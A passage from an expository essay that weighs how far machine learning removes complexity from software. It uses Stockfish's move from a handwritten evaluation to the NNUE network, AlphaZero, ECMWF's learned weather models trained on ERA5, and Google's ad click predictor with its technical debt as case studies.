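A chess-playing program, called an engine, has two main parts. The search plays out possible continuations, and the evaluation scores the position at the end of each, roughly in pawns. The search then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Stockfish saves time with a method called alpha-beta. Suppose one move guarantees a score of at least +0.5, and the first reply examined to a second move leaves only +0.2. The opponent could choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most +0.2, and the search can skip the other replies to it.

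Stockfish's old evaluation, now called the classical evaluation, added up terms that chess players would recognise. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists the main ones in version 8: material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. The engine calculated many of these for White and for Black and took the difference. It also kept separate values for the middle game and the endgame, and shifted gradually from one to the other as pieces left the board. For example, using invented figures, a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) might be worth 0.2 in the middle game, 0.8 in the endgame and 0.5 halfway between them.

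Experts chose the concepts, then tuned the values on Fishtest, a public system in which volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the current engine and a modified one. As results arrive, Fishtest calculates how much more probable they are if the change brings a small gain than if it brings none. The change passes when this ratio reaches about 19 (a natural logarithm of 2.94) and fails when it falls to about 1/19 (−2.94).

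People could read the handwritten terms line by line, but the terms were still entangled with one another. In May 2016 Stéphane Nicolet simplified the treatment of doubled pawns, which stand one behind the other on the same file. His commit (a recorded change to the code), preserved in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20160513-1101* (2016), also adjusted the table of values for each piece on each square to compensate. The first test took 36,094 games.

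### A network that updates instead of recalculating

The network added to the classical evaluation is an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design Yu Nasu invented for shogi, or Japanese chess. It has to be fast because the search needs scores for tens of millions of positions a second, and most of its speed comes from how it represents the board. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes the first version in detail.

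The input consists of two lists of 41,024 entries, one list for each king. Each entry is 1 or 0 depending on whether a statement such as "my king is on e1 and my knight is on g1" is true. For each of the king's 64 squares, there are 640 combinations of a square and one of ten kinds of piece (the pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens of either side). An unused extra entry for each king square, apparently left over from shogi, makes 641, and 64 × 641 = 41,024. At most 30 entries in a list can be 1, because there are never more than 30 pieces besides the kings.

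Each of the 41,024 entries has a column of 256 weights, which makes about 10.5 million weights in total. The network adds the columns of the entries that are 1, plus a set of constants, to get 256 numbers called the accumulator. It does this once for each king, using the same weights. Three small layers with about 17,500 more weights then turn the two accumulators into one score.

When a knight moves from g1 to f3, only two entries in each list change. The program subtracts the column for the knight on g1 and adds the column for the knight on f3. Here is the update with invented weights and an accumulator of three numbers instead of 256:

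| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator before the move | 12 | −5 | 40 |
| Subtract: knight on g1 | 3 | −2 | 10 |
| Add: knight on f3 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Accumulator after the move | 16 | −2 | 34 |

The network then raises negative numbers to 0 and cuts large ones to 127, so the next layer receives 16, 0 and 34. In the real network, updating the accumulator after an ordinary move takes 512 additions and subtractions for each king. Adding up 30 columns from scratch would take 7,680 operations, and multiplying the whole list by the weights would take over ten million. A capture changes a third entry in the list. A king's move takes much more work, because every entry in that king's list includes the king's square. The weights are whole numbers, so when the search takes a move back, reversing the update restores the accumulator exactly.

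Even so, the network halved the engine's speed, from about 100 million positions a second to about 50 million. The engine played better despite the slowdown. In a first test of 60,000 games, which Stockfish's developers published with their announcement, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale. A player rated *d* Elo points higher is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available game points, which is 63% for a difference of 93.

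### The deletion

The developers kept the classical evaluation for five more releases without improving it. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation from the commit that removed it. They had hoped to use it as a source of new inputs to the network or ideas for the search, but this "did not materialize". They judged it "probably the best of its class" but no longer important to the engine's strength, and saw little reason to maintain code that made up roughly 25% of Stockfish. It was last used to score positions in which one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened Stockfish by about 2 Elo points.

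By then an engine using only the classical evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than one using the network. Removing the classical code, which Stockfish rarely ran, weakened the engine by 2 points. Under the formula, an engine with an Elo lead of 250 scores about 81 points in 100 games, against 50.3 for a lead of 2. The Chessprogramming wiki attributes the removal to Stockfish 16, of June 2023, but Stockfish's release notes show that the first release without the handwritten evaluation was 16.1, of February 2024.

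### Where the chess knowledge went

Some of the knowledge in the handwritten evaluation went into the training data. Developers had the classical engine search millions of positions to a moderate depth, then trained the first networks to predict the resulting scores from the board alone. The networks could learn more from those scores than the handwritten terms contained, because a score from a search reflects what happens several moves later.

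People also had to choose what counts as the right answer. Chess for All Ages' *Stockfish NNUE Dev* (2020) describes a setting called lambda, which controls how closely training follows the engine's evaluation. The rest of the target comes from the result of the game:

target = λ × evaluation + (1 − λ) × result.

If the engine gave White a 70% chance and the game ended in a draw, which counts as 0.5, the target is 0.70 with λ = 1, 0.50 with λ = 0, and 0.65 with λ = 0.75. Raising λ gives more weight to the engine's evaluation, which may be wrong, and less to the game's result, which may depend on a blunder forty moves later.

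The answers soon began to come from another engine, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project whose large network learns from games against itself. It supplied billions of positions for Stockfish 14 in 2021. Stockfish's developers trained the network in the latest release, Stockfish 19, on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. The release commit, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), is dated 5 September 2026. The data contains almost no human opinions about chess, but people have to generate it, store it and choose the order of the training stages. cp4space noted that generating the data takes orders of magnitude more computing than training on it.

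Chess concepts have also returned as inputs to the network. In November 2025 the developers added inputs for pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second. The commit, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), describes over half a year of work and a discussion of more than 11,000 messages. In April 2026 they added inputs for pawns pushing against other pawns, and Stockfish 19 has new inputs for pairs of pawns. "Threats" and "pawns" were headings in the classical evaluation. People now choose only which relations the network receives, and the network learns the value of each in training.

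The threat inputs add no information, since the positions of the pieces already determine which pieces attack which. A bigger network could presumably learn to work out the attacks itself, but it would be slower. The inputs are therefore accidental complexity if the task is to find the best move, because they only make up for the limits of hardware, but not if the task is to find a good move before the clock runs out, as in every tournament, because speed is then part of the problem.

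Until 2023, Stockfish used its classical evaluation to score lopsided positions quickly. Stockfish 16.1 used a second, smaller network for this, much like what was suggested in the commit that removed the classical evaluation. Stockfish 19 has dropped that network because it scored some of the positions it was meant for inaccurately. The decision about when to accept a rougher score in exchange for speed therefore lasted three years longer than the code that first implemented it.

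The search is still handwritten code, and developers keep refining it. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, corrects the network's scores using patterns encountered during the search. The first network received no information about castling rights or en passant captures, and handwritten code adjusted its output for the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. These omissions were acceptable because the search used the network only for an approximate score at the end of each line.

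The developers still test every change on Fishtest, but they decide which results count. In February 2026, a wider middle layer failed the short-game test after 189,184 games, then passed the long-game test after 37,902. The developers adopted it anyway, as the release list of Stockfish (2026) shows. They also choose the opening positions for test games, and for version 16.1 they replaced the existing collection with one ten times larger.

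### AlphaZero and the concepts in its weights

DeepMind's AlphaZero is better evidence than Stockfish's first networks that a computer can do without human chess ideas, because those networks learned from an engine full of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a system that was given only the rules, started from random play, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. It beat the Stockfish of the time in a match. Handwritten engines had not reached their limit, however. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, the last major release before the network, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost.

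AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns an expected result and a probability for each possible move. A search uses both to decide which lines to explore. The system plays games against itself, with 800 simulated continuations per move. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the moves the search favored and the results of the games. The improved network makes the search better, which produces better games to learn from.

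AlphaZero's program generates all its own data, so if the calculation is deterministic, its weights contain hardly more information than the training code and the rules. A short program can therefore play chess well, but only after playing millions of games against itself. Measured by information, chess has little essential complexity. The difficulty is working out what the rules imply, and both handwritten evaluations and trained weights store the results of that work so that the program doesn't have to repeat it during a game.

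People still had plenty to decide when the network was given "only the rules". In the training runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, 20% of the games were played to the end, while in the others a side resigned when its expected score fell to 5%. Random noise made up a quarter of the initial move probabilities, to keep the games varied. The network also received the number of times a position had occurred and a count of moves towards the fifty-move rule. Each of these choices affects what the network can learn, though none of them sets the value of a bishop.

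McGrath and colleagues looked inside the network for the concepts that Stockfish's programmers had written into Stockfish 8's evaluation. They also wrote 116 functions of their own for simpler features, such as pins and forks. For each layer, at many points in training, they fitted a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 outputs to predict each concept in positions from human games, then tested it on other positions. As controls, they tried to predict the same concepts directly from the board and to predict random numbers from the layers.

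They could predict many of the concepts more accurately from the network's layers than from the board. The board already contains everything needed to calculate king safety, so the network had only put that information into a form from which a simple sum could predict it. When they used the concepts to predict the network's expected result, material dominated early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run produced a very similar sequence.

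A program that no human taught arrived at something close to king safety, which suggests that the concept belongs to chess and not merely to the habits of chess players. King safety is therefore plausibly essential by the test of comparing a written and a learned version of the same task. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions were incomplete and that a correlation doesn't prove the network uses the concept when it chooses a move. The network also contains ideas that the programmers of the classical evaluation never had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted some of these ideas from AlphaZero and had four of the world's top grandmasters study example positions to see whether people could understand and apply them.

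### Playing without search

A network might be able to replace the search as well as the evaluation. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, which would have taken about 8,864 days on one machine. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the resulting 15.3 billion scores. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move and picks the best, without looking any further ahead.

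The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. The gap may arise because people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, or because programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The two groups of opponents may also not be comparable. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament among engines as well.

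| Engine | Tournament Elo without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2711 |

The engines differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so comparisons between rows are rough. Within a row, search adds more than 400 Elo points. The transformer has about 25 times as many weights as Stockfish's first network, yet it finished 412 Elo points below the program that supplied its training answers. At that gap, it should score about 9 points in 100 games. Handwritten search seems to handle part of the complexity of chess far more compactly than weights do.

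Two small decisions about data caused faults in the transformer's play, which the researchers wrote extra code to address. The transformer receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. One piece of code checks for this. The second fault came from the labels. Stockfish's output distinguished quick wins from slow ones, but the researchers lost that information when they recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. When several winning moves scored equally, the program sometimes switched between plans and failed to win. The second piece of code therefore uses Stockfish to choose the move when the five best moves all score above 99%.

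*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes how Leela's developers built stronger networks for play without search by adapting the architecture to chess. One of them, BT4, won all five games against a player rated above 2100 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). In competition, though, small networks with fast handwritten search have done better. Stockfish, which has this design, beat Leela in six successive finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship between 2022 and 2025, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*. Sutton argues for search as well as learning, so his argument covers both engines.

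### Decisions that nobody makes any more

Chess supports Ng's claim that learning reduces essential complexity. Neither Stockfish's developers nor anyone else now decides how much to penalize a doubled pawn in an endgame, or how much mobility makes up for an exposed king, and the engine plays better. Testing was already heavy before the network, so the work did not simply move there. Nicolet's change to the doubled pawns needed tens of thousands of games four years before Stockfish had a network. The months spent on threat inputs are also a weak objection, because they strengthened an engine that had overtaken the classical evaluation long before. In Brooks's arithmetic, *t* was greater than 1 for this part of the program.

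Chess is unusually favourable to learning, however. A program can determine the result of every game from the rules with very little computation, so developers can generate as many examples as their computing resources allow and have a computer judge every change. The measure of success, winning games, is also what the developers want. The network's mistakes do little harm, because the search corrects many of them and the worst outcome is a lost game. Stockfish still relies on written rules for tasks that require exactness, such as deciding which moves are legal.

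The developers gave up the ability to see what made up a score. When the classical evaluation gave a position −0.6, a user could break the score down and find, say, −0.9 for king safety and +0.3 for mobility. The network gives only the total, and probing it for concepts is a research project that yields approximations. The old breakdown explained less than it appeared to, because the values came from tuning and nobody could say why king safety should count for 0.9 and not 0.8. But developers could use it to find where to look when the engine misjudged a position. They can still trace errors this way in the handwritten parts of Stockfish. Before releasing version 18, they found and fixed a rare error in how the engine detected repeated positions involving en passant captures and pinned pieces. When the small second network misjudged positions, there was no faulty line to correct, and they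 removed the whole network.

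## Weather forecasting: a learned model trained on a written model's output

Physicists have equations for how air moves, but nobody can measure the whole atmosphere and no computer can simulate every gust. Unlike a chess program, which can follow the rules of chess exactly, a written forecasting program therefore relies heavily on approximations, and it can run to millions of lines. Neural networks now beat the best of these programs on most standard measures of accuracy for forecasts up to ten days ahead. But the networks learned mainly from an archive that a written program had helped to produce, much as Stockfish's first network learned from the handwritten evaluation, so it is harder to say how much complexity they removed.

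### Equations on a grid

The written method, numerical weather prediction, divides the atmosphere into a grid and stores the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at each point. Equations for the conservation of momentum, mass and energy give the rate at which each value changes, and the program applies the changes over many short time steps. Suppose a wind of 10 metres per second blows into a town, and the air upwind gets colder by 1°C every 100 km. The wind alone then cools the town by 0.36°C an hour, so a ten-minute step lowers the temperature there by 0.06°C.

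The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a program of this kind called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). ECMWF issued its first operational forecast in August 1979. By ECMWF's count, its simulations then held fewer than a million numbers at any one time, on a grid with points 208 km apart. They now hold 452 billion, with points 9 km apart, 137 vertical levels and 51 parallel forecasts.

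Even a 9 km grid is too coarse for many clouds. Scientists therefore write formulas, called parametrizations, that estimate the combined effect of small processes from the values on the grid. They keep revising these formulas. In May 2026, for example, ECMWF (2026) introduced a new version of its scheme for convection and clouds, because the old one kept too much heavy rain in one place instead of moving it inland from the sea.

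### Fitting the starting state to observations

A forecast also needs a starting state, and instruments measure only a small part of it. Data assimilation fills in the rest. It begins with a short forecast from the previous starting state, called the background, and adjusts it towards the new observations. Persson and Grazzini, in *User Guide to ECMWF forecasts products*, explain the principle with a single number. If *F* is the background value, *O* the observation, and σ_F and σ_O the typical sizes of their errors, the best estimate is the value of *S* that minimises

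*J*(*S*) = ½ (*F* − *S*)²/σ_F² + ½ (*O* − *S*)²/σ_O².

Suppose the background puts the temperature at 10°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer reads 13°C with a typical error of 2°C. The minimum is at 10.6°C, much closer to the background because the background is more reliable.

The full version does this for the whole atmosphere at once. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

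*J* = *J*_b + *J*_o + *J*_q + *J*_c.

The terms measure the distance from the background, the distance from the observations, the error of the model itself, and the strength of fast waves that a realistic starting state should not contain. The first two are

*J*_b + *J*_o = ½ δ*x*ᵀ*B*⁻¹δ*x* + ½ (*H*δ*x* − *d*)ᵀ*R*⁻¹(*H*δ*x* − *d*).

Here δ*x* is the correction to the background, and *d* is the difference between the real observations and those expected from the background. *B* and *R* replace σ_F² and σ_O², and also include information about which errors tend to occur together. *H* converts the state of the atmosphere into what each instrument would measure. A satellite measures radiation, not temperature, so the program must calculate the radiation that would reach it from a given atmosphere. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, fits a sequence of states to 12 hours of observations, and the result is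 called the analysis.

Variational assimilation is mathematically close to training because both follow a gradient to reduce an objective, although assimilation finds a state of the atmosphere and training finds a program. ECMWF's *How did the Integrated Forecasting System get its name?* describes how programmers rewrote the entire forecasting model, partly so that it could supply the gradients, and needed ten years to bring variational assimilation into use. Machine-learning software now derives the equivalent backward pass automatically, so much of that labour was accidental.

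The IFS had more than 2 million lines of code, according to the same 2018 article. An older version had about 1.3 million, according to ECMWF's *Code and configuration*, and a release that could make forecasts but not assimilate data had about 0.5 million. Much of the written program was therefore outside the part that makes forecasts.

Some of that bulk has nothing to do with the weather. *Modernisation of the Integrated Forecasting System* (Sleigh, Bennet and colleagues) calls ECMWF's own code brittle, hard to test and "larger and more complex than is necessary". A project to restructure it runs from 2025 to 2029, according to Lange (2025). The code is also hard to navigate, and *Making sense of complexity* (Albughdadi, Sleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that answers questions such as which subroutine sets the cloud fraction. Nobody could give a comparable answer about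 a forecasting network's weights, but ECMWF's code is evidently hard to understand even though it is readable.

### GraphCast and AIFS

In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) replaced the equations and parametrizations with a neural network trained at Google DeepMind. GraphCast takes the present state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. Each state has 227 numbers at each of 1,038,240 grid points, or nearly 236 million in all.

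The network first maps these numbers onto a coarser mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. The points exchange information with their neighbours in sixteen rounds, along both short and long connections, so information about a distant storm can cross the globe in a few rounds. A last layer converts the result into a change at each point of the original grid. The designers gave the network no rules for how air moves, although their choice of a mesh over a sphere builds in some geography.

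Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 and compared its forecasts for 2018 with those of HRES, then ECMWF's most detailed single forecast. They scored 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of them, and its advantage was statistically significant on 89.9% of them. It also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than HRES at lead times from 18 hours to almost five days. It predicted extreme heat better than HRES five and ten days ahead, but worse 12 hours ahead. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while HRES took around an hour on a supercomputer.

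ECMWF has since built its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it became operational on 25 February 2025. ECMWF supports it around the clock alongside the IFS. AIFS Single produces one forecast, and AIFS ENS produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Version 2 of both went live on 12 May 2026, the same day as a new version of the IFS, Cycle 50r1. On that day ECMWF also stopped running GraphCast and other outside models it had been testing. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that version 2's errors in wave height are about 10% smaller than those of the new IFS, and that it also predicts snow cover better.

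GraphCast has 36.7 million weights, which take up about 147 megabytes at four bytes each. Half a million lines of code, at 40 characters a line, would take up 20 megabytes. By this estimate, the learned program is about 7 times as large as the written one it stands in for, compared with about 100,000 times for modular addition. The comparison is rough, since GraphCast works on a coarser grid than HRES and predicts fewer variables, but it suggests that a good weather model needs a lot of content whether people write it or train it.

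### What came in with the data

GraphCast's training data came from ERA5, an archive of past weather that ECMWF produced by reanalysis, which means applying one assimilation system to decades of observations. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues explain in *Global reanalysis* that ERA5 uses 4D-Var and the version of the IFS, ECMWF's written model, that was operational in 2016. Every number in ERA5 combines measurements with a forecast by that model.

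Much of the information in ERA5 comes from the IFS, the written model, rather than from observations. ERA5 took in about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and 24 million by the end of 2018. GraphCast uses four states a day from ERA5, which together contain about 943 million numbers. That is roughly 1,260 numbers for each observation in 1979 and 39 in 2018. Neighbouring numbers are closely related, so the observations determine more of the data than these ratios suggest. But over an ocean with few instruments, a network trained on ERA5 mostly learns what the IFS calculated there.

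The network can forecast better than the model that made its data because ERA5 consists of predictions corrected with observations, not ten-day forecasts. In every 12-hour window, assimilation adjusts the written model's state to fit new observations more closely. A network that learns to predict the next state in the archive can therefore learn to avoid mistakes that the written equations make repeatedly.

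Some mistakes remain in the archive. Hersbach and colleagues report an artificial upward jump in temperatures high in the stratosphere in 2000, caused by a change in the background errors assumed in the assimilation (*B* in the formula above). The affected levels are among the 37 on which Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast, and the data don't mark the jump as artificial. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their main comparison because ERA5's rainfall has known biases.

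The dependence continues after training. GraphCast and AIFS both need a starting state, and AIFS takes it from the IFS analysis at every run. In Cycle 50r1, ECMWF improved the IFS's treatment of the ocean and of snow on sea ice, which changed the analysis. When ECMWF started the first version of AIFS from the new analysis, its errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20%, as Clare and colleagues report. The two programs are entangled, so an improvement to the written one made the learned one's temperature forecasts worse, even though no one had changed AIFS's code.

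ECMWF had to retrain the network but had only five months of data from early versions of the new system. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, tried finishing the training on the new data alone, but the network either fitted those months too closely or failed to learn the new behaviour. Mixing the new data with older analyses worked better. Even so, version 2's forecasts of Arctic temperatures from the new analysis were up to 30% worse than its predecessor's from the old one. Each network was scored against the analysis it started from, and the decline is less evident against real observations.

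Whether learning removed complexity depends on what the task includes. For someone who already has an analysis and wants a forecast, it did. The equations, the cloud formulas and the tangled code around them are gone, and four weeks of training did what had taken specialists decades. In Brooks's arithmetic, *t* was well above 1 for that step. For ECMWF, which has to produce the analysis, most of the written program remains. It cannot delete the forecast model as Stockfish's developers deleted the classical evaluation, because assimilation needs that model to calculate the background. It now has to maintain both the written and learned models and keep them compatible. ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026) describes the aim as "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine strengths, and Lam and colleagues likewise warned against regarding GraphCast as a replacement.

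### Squared error and the blurred forecast

A learned model's behaviour comes partly from its training objective, whereas the written model's comes from physics. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise the squared difference between its predicted state and ERA5, weighted by altitude. These weights helped determine where the forecasts were good. HRES outperformed GraphCast mainly in the stratosphere, where the weights were lowest. GraphCast was significantly better than HRES on 89.9% of the targets, rising to 96.9% when the highest level was excluded and 99.7% when the two highest were excluded.

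Squared error has a less obvious effect when the future is uncertain. Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike either of two harbours, A and B. The wind will be 30 metres per second at the harbour it strikes and 10 at the other. A forecaster can predict 30 for one harbour and 10 for the other, or 20 for both.

| Forecast for A and B | Squared error if the storm strikes A | If it strikes B | Average |
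|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| 20 and 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The second forecast describes weather that cannot happen, yet its average error is half as large. With a probability *p* that the storm strikes A, the expected squared error of predicting *x* there is

*p*(*x* − 30)² + (1 − *p*)(*x* − 10)²,

and setting its slope to zero gives *x* = 30*p* + 10(1 − *p*), the mean. A harbour with a one-in-five chance of the storm would get a forecast of 14 metres per second, which would persuade nobody to secure the boats. On a map, the same averaging smears a sharp storm into a wide, weak one.

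GraphCast's forecasts become blurrier at longer lead times, and training it to predict more steps ahead makes them both more accurate and blurrier. Blurring can reduce a forecast's measured error, so it might explain why GraphCast beat HRES. Lam and colleagues tested this by fitting a blurring filter to each model's forecasts to minimise their error. GraphCast was still more accurate than HRES on 88.0% of the targets, so blurring accounts for only a small part of its lead.

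Another remedy is to train the network to produce an ensemble, and to score all its forecasts together. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If *X* and *X*′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble and *y* is what happened, then

CRPS = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|.

The first part of the score penalises distance from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread. In the harbour example, where a lower score is better, an ensemble in which every forecast is 20 scores 10. One in which every forecast puts the storm at A also scores 10 on average. If half the forecasts put the storm at A and half at B, the score is 10 minus 5, or 5, so blurring the forecasts no longer gives the best score.

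However, the new objective does not penalise impossible combinations of weather in different places. An ensemble in which half the forecasts predict a gale in both harbours and half predict one in neither would also score 5, because the objective scores each harbour separately. Developers have to discourage such combinations in some other way. AIFS ENS v2 has a new objective that works at several spatial scales, and Clare and colleagues credit it, along with other changes, with a better representation of atmospheric structures.

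The makers of a single forecast still have to choose between accuracy and realism. AIFS Single v2 smooths its forecasts less than version 1.1 did, which makes its squared error slightly worse. Chantry and colleagues nevertheless consider it the more useful forecast, based on a judgement about what a forecast is for that cannot be learned from the archive.

### Physical consistency and record heat

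The equations in a written model keep wind, pressure and temperature consistent with one another, but nothing guarantees this in a network. In *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, Bonavita (2023) examined Pangu-Weather, an earlier learned model, and concluded that its forecasts lack the fidelity and physical consistency of physics-based ones. He suspected the same of similar models.

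Averaging explains part of this. If a storm may pass on either side of a town, bringing a strong wind from the north or an equally strong one from the south, the mean of the two is calm air. Averaging does not explain some other faults, and developers have responded to those by adding physics back. *FastNet* (2025) changes the training objective to make a network's forecasts more consistent. AIFS has fixed bounds that prevent it from predicting negative amounts of rain. Stockfish's developers similarly gave their network information about threats that it could have worked out for itself.

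Clare and colleagues also report that version 2 of AIFS Single correctly forms the Hadley circulation, the loop in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Version 1.1 made the vertical winds too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Correcting this did not directly improve the usual accuracy scores, so developers could not rely on those scores to expose the fault, and someone who knew what the circulation should look like had to check for it.

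Record-breaking weather is a harder test, because a network's training data may contain no such values. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared learned and physical models on records and found that the learned ones underestimated both how often records occur and how extreme they are, especially for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that this compares different kinds of forecast. A network trained on squared error predicts the mean of the possible outcomes, which is bound to fall short of a record. HRES, a physical model, simulates one possible course of the weather, so it may reach the record or overshoot it.

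Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, including two learned ones: WeatherNext 2, which was trained on the CRPS, and GenCast, which generates forecasts by gradually removing random noise. They also tested a version of the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The test covered temperatures over land in 2022. They defined a record as any value above the ERA5 maximum for the same place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017.

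| Ensemble | Improvement over the IFS in predicting whether a record occurs, three days ahead | Records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% |
| IFS, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

Learned models predicted record heat better than the IFS at every lead time tested, up to five days, contrary to the claim that they cannot predict it. Correcting the IFS ensemble removed most of its missed records without any new physics. Many of those misses occurred because the ensemble's forecasts were too similar to one another. The corrected ensemble predicted records too often, whereas the learned ensembles gave them about the right probability.

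The study covers one year and one kind of extreme, so it does not show how well learned models predict a storm's strongest winds, which other researchers have found they underestimate. Its main reference was again ECMWF's analysis, although checks against weather stations gave consistent results.

### Forecasting without the written model

The learned models described so far all start from an analysis. Training a network to start from instrument readings instead is a better test of whether the written model is dispensable. *Aardvark weather* (2024) describes the first learned system to cover the whole process from observations to forecast. The system takes about one second on four graphics processors, whereas HRES needed roughly 1,000 node-hours for assimilation and forecasting (a node-hour is one hour's work by one of a supercomputer's machines). The developers report that Aardvark outperformed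 operational systems on several tasks. However, they used ERA5 in training it, so it still depends on the written model for training, though not for forecasting.

ECMWF's GraphDOP learns directly from observations, as *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) explains. An encoder combines satellite radiation measurements and readings from weather stations and other instruments into an internal description of the atmosphere. A processor carries that description forward in time, as the equations do in the IFS, and a decoder predicts later instrument readings. A user can request a predicted reading where no instrument exists by supplying the time, position, altitude and, for a satellite, the viewing angle. Requesting one at every point of a grid produces an ordinary weather map.

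Nobody has to write the function *H* or the cloud formulas for GraphDOP, and it isn't trained on ERA5, so it doesn't inherit the choices of ERA5's makers. People still decide which instruments to include and what information about each to give the network. The observations also have gaps and faults, which 4D-Var handles with written screening rules.

GraphDOP and its successors show that medium-range forecasts are possible without a physical model, but ECMWF has not yet put such a system into operation. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) still describes the approach as a rapidly evolving line of research. In slides for its users, ECMWF (2026) lists two parallel streams of development, one that keeps the physics, alone or combined with learning, and one that learns the whole process.

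## Advertising and other production systems: the software that grows around a model

Nobody has equations for whether a person will click on an advertisement, or could write a rule for every pairing of a search query with an ad, so companies began using learned models for this early. Unlike a weather forecast, which does not change the weather, a click predictor helps determine which ads people see, and so which clicks it can learn from later. Its inputs also come from other programs, and other programs use its output. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the predictor Google used for ads in its search results, and much of the paper concerns work outside the learning algorithm.

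### A simple model with billions of weights

When someone types a query, Google's system finds ads whose advertisers chose matching keywords. An auction then determines which ads to show, in what order, and what each advertiser pays for a click. The auction uses the advertisers' bids and an estimate of the probability that the person will click each ad. If an advertiser offers $2 a click and the probability is 3%, showing the ad brings in at most 6 cents on average. An error in the estimated probability therefore causes an error in the expected revenue.

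The model was a logistic regression, which amounts to a network with a single layer. Each input, or feature, records something about the query or the ad, such as a word it contains. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

A score of −4 gives a *p* of 1.8%, and −3 gives 4.7%. Once the person has clicked or not, training adjusts the weights used in the prediction by amounts that depend on how far *p* was from the outcome. The model had billions of weights, but a typical example used only hundreds. In some of Google's models, half of the distinct features occurred only once in billions of examples.

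McMahan and colleagues fit the whole learning procedure into about fifteen lines of pseudocode, but they also had to save memory, look for errors that affected only one country or topic, correct biased predictions and keep track of features. Some of this work was plainly accidental. For example, they stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 64 only because memory costs money. This saved 75% of the memory for weights with no measurable loss of accuracy.

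Other parts involved decisions about data. Clicks are rare, so the engineers trained on every query that led to a click and only a fraction of the rest. Suppose 1,000 queries each show one ad, and 20 lead to a click. Keeping one in ten of the other 980 leaves 118 examples, 17% of them clicks, so a model trained on them would greatly overestimate the chance of a click. The engineers corrected for this in the objective, which in this example would count each unclicked query they kept ten times, restoring the true rate of 20 in 1,000. Anyone who changes the fraction kept must change the objective to match, or the auction will use the wrong probabilities.

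### Technical debt

Ward Cunningham coined the term technical debt in 1992 for the future work a team takes on by doing something the quick way now. Copying code instead of sharing it may save an afternoon, but every later correction then has to be made twice. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues, several of whom also described the click predictor, argued that teams can build and release learned systems quickly and cheaply but find them expensive to maintain, because such systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and others of their own.

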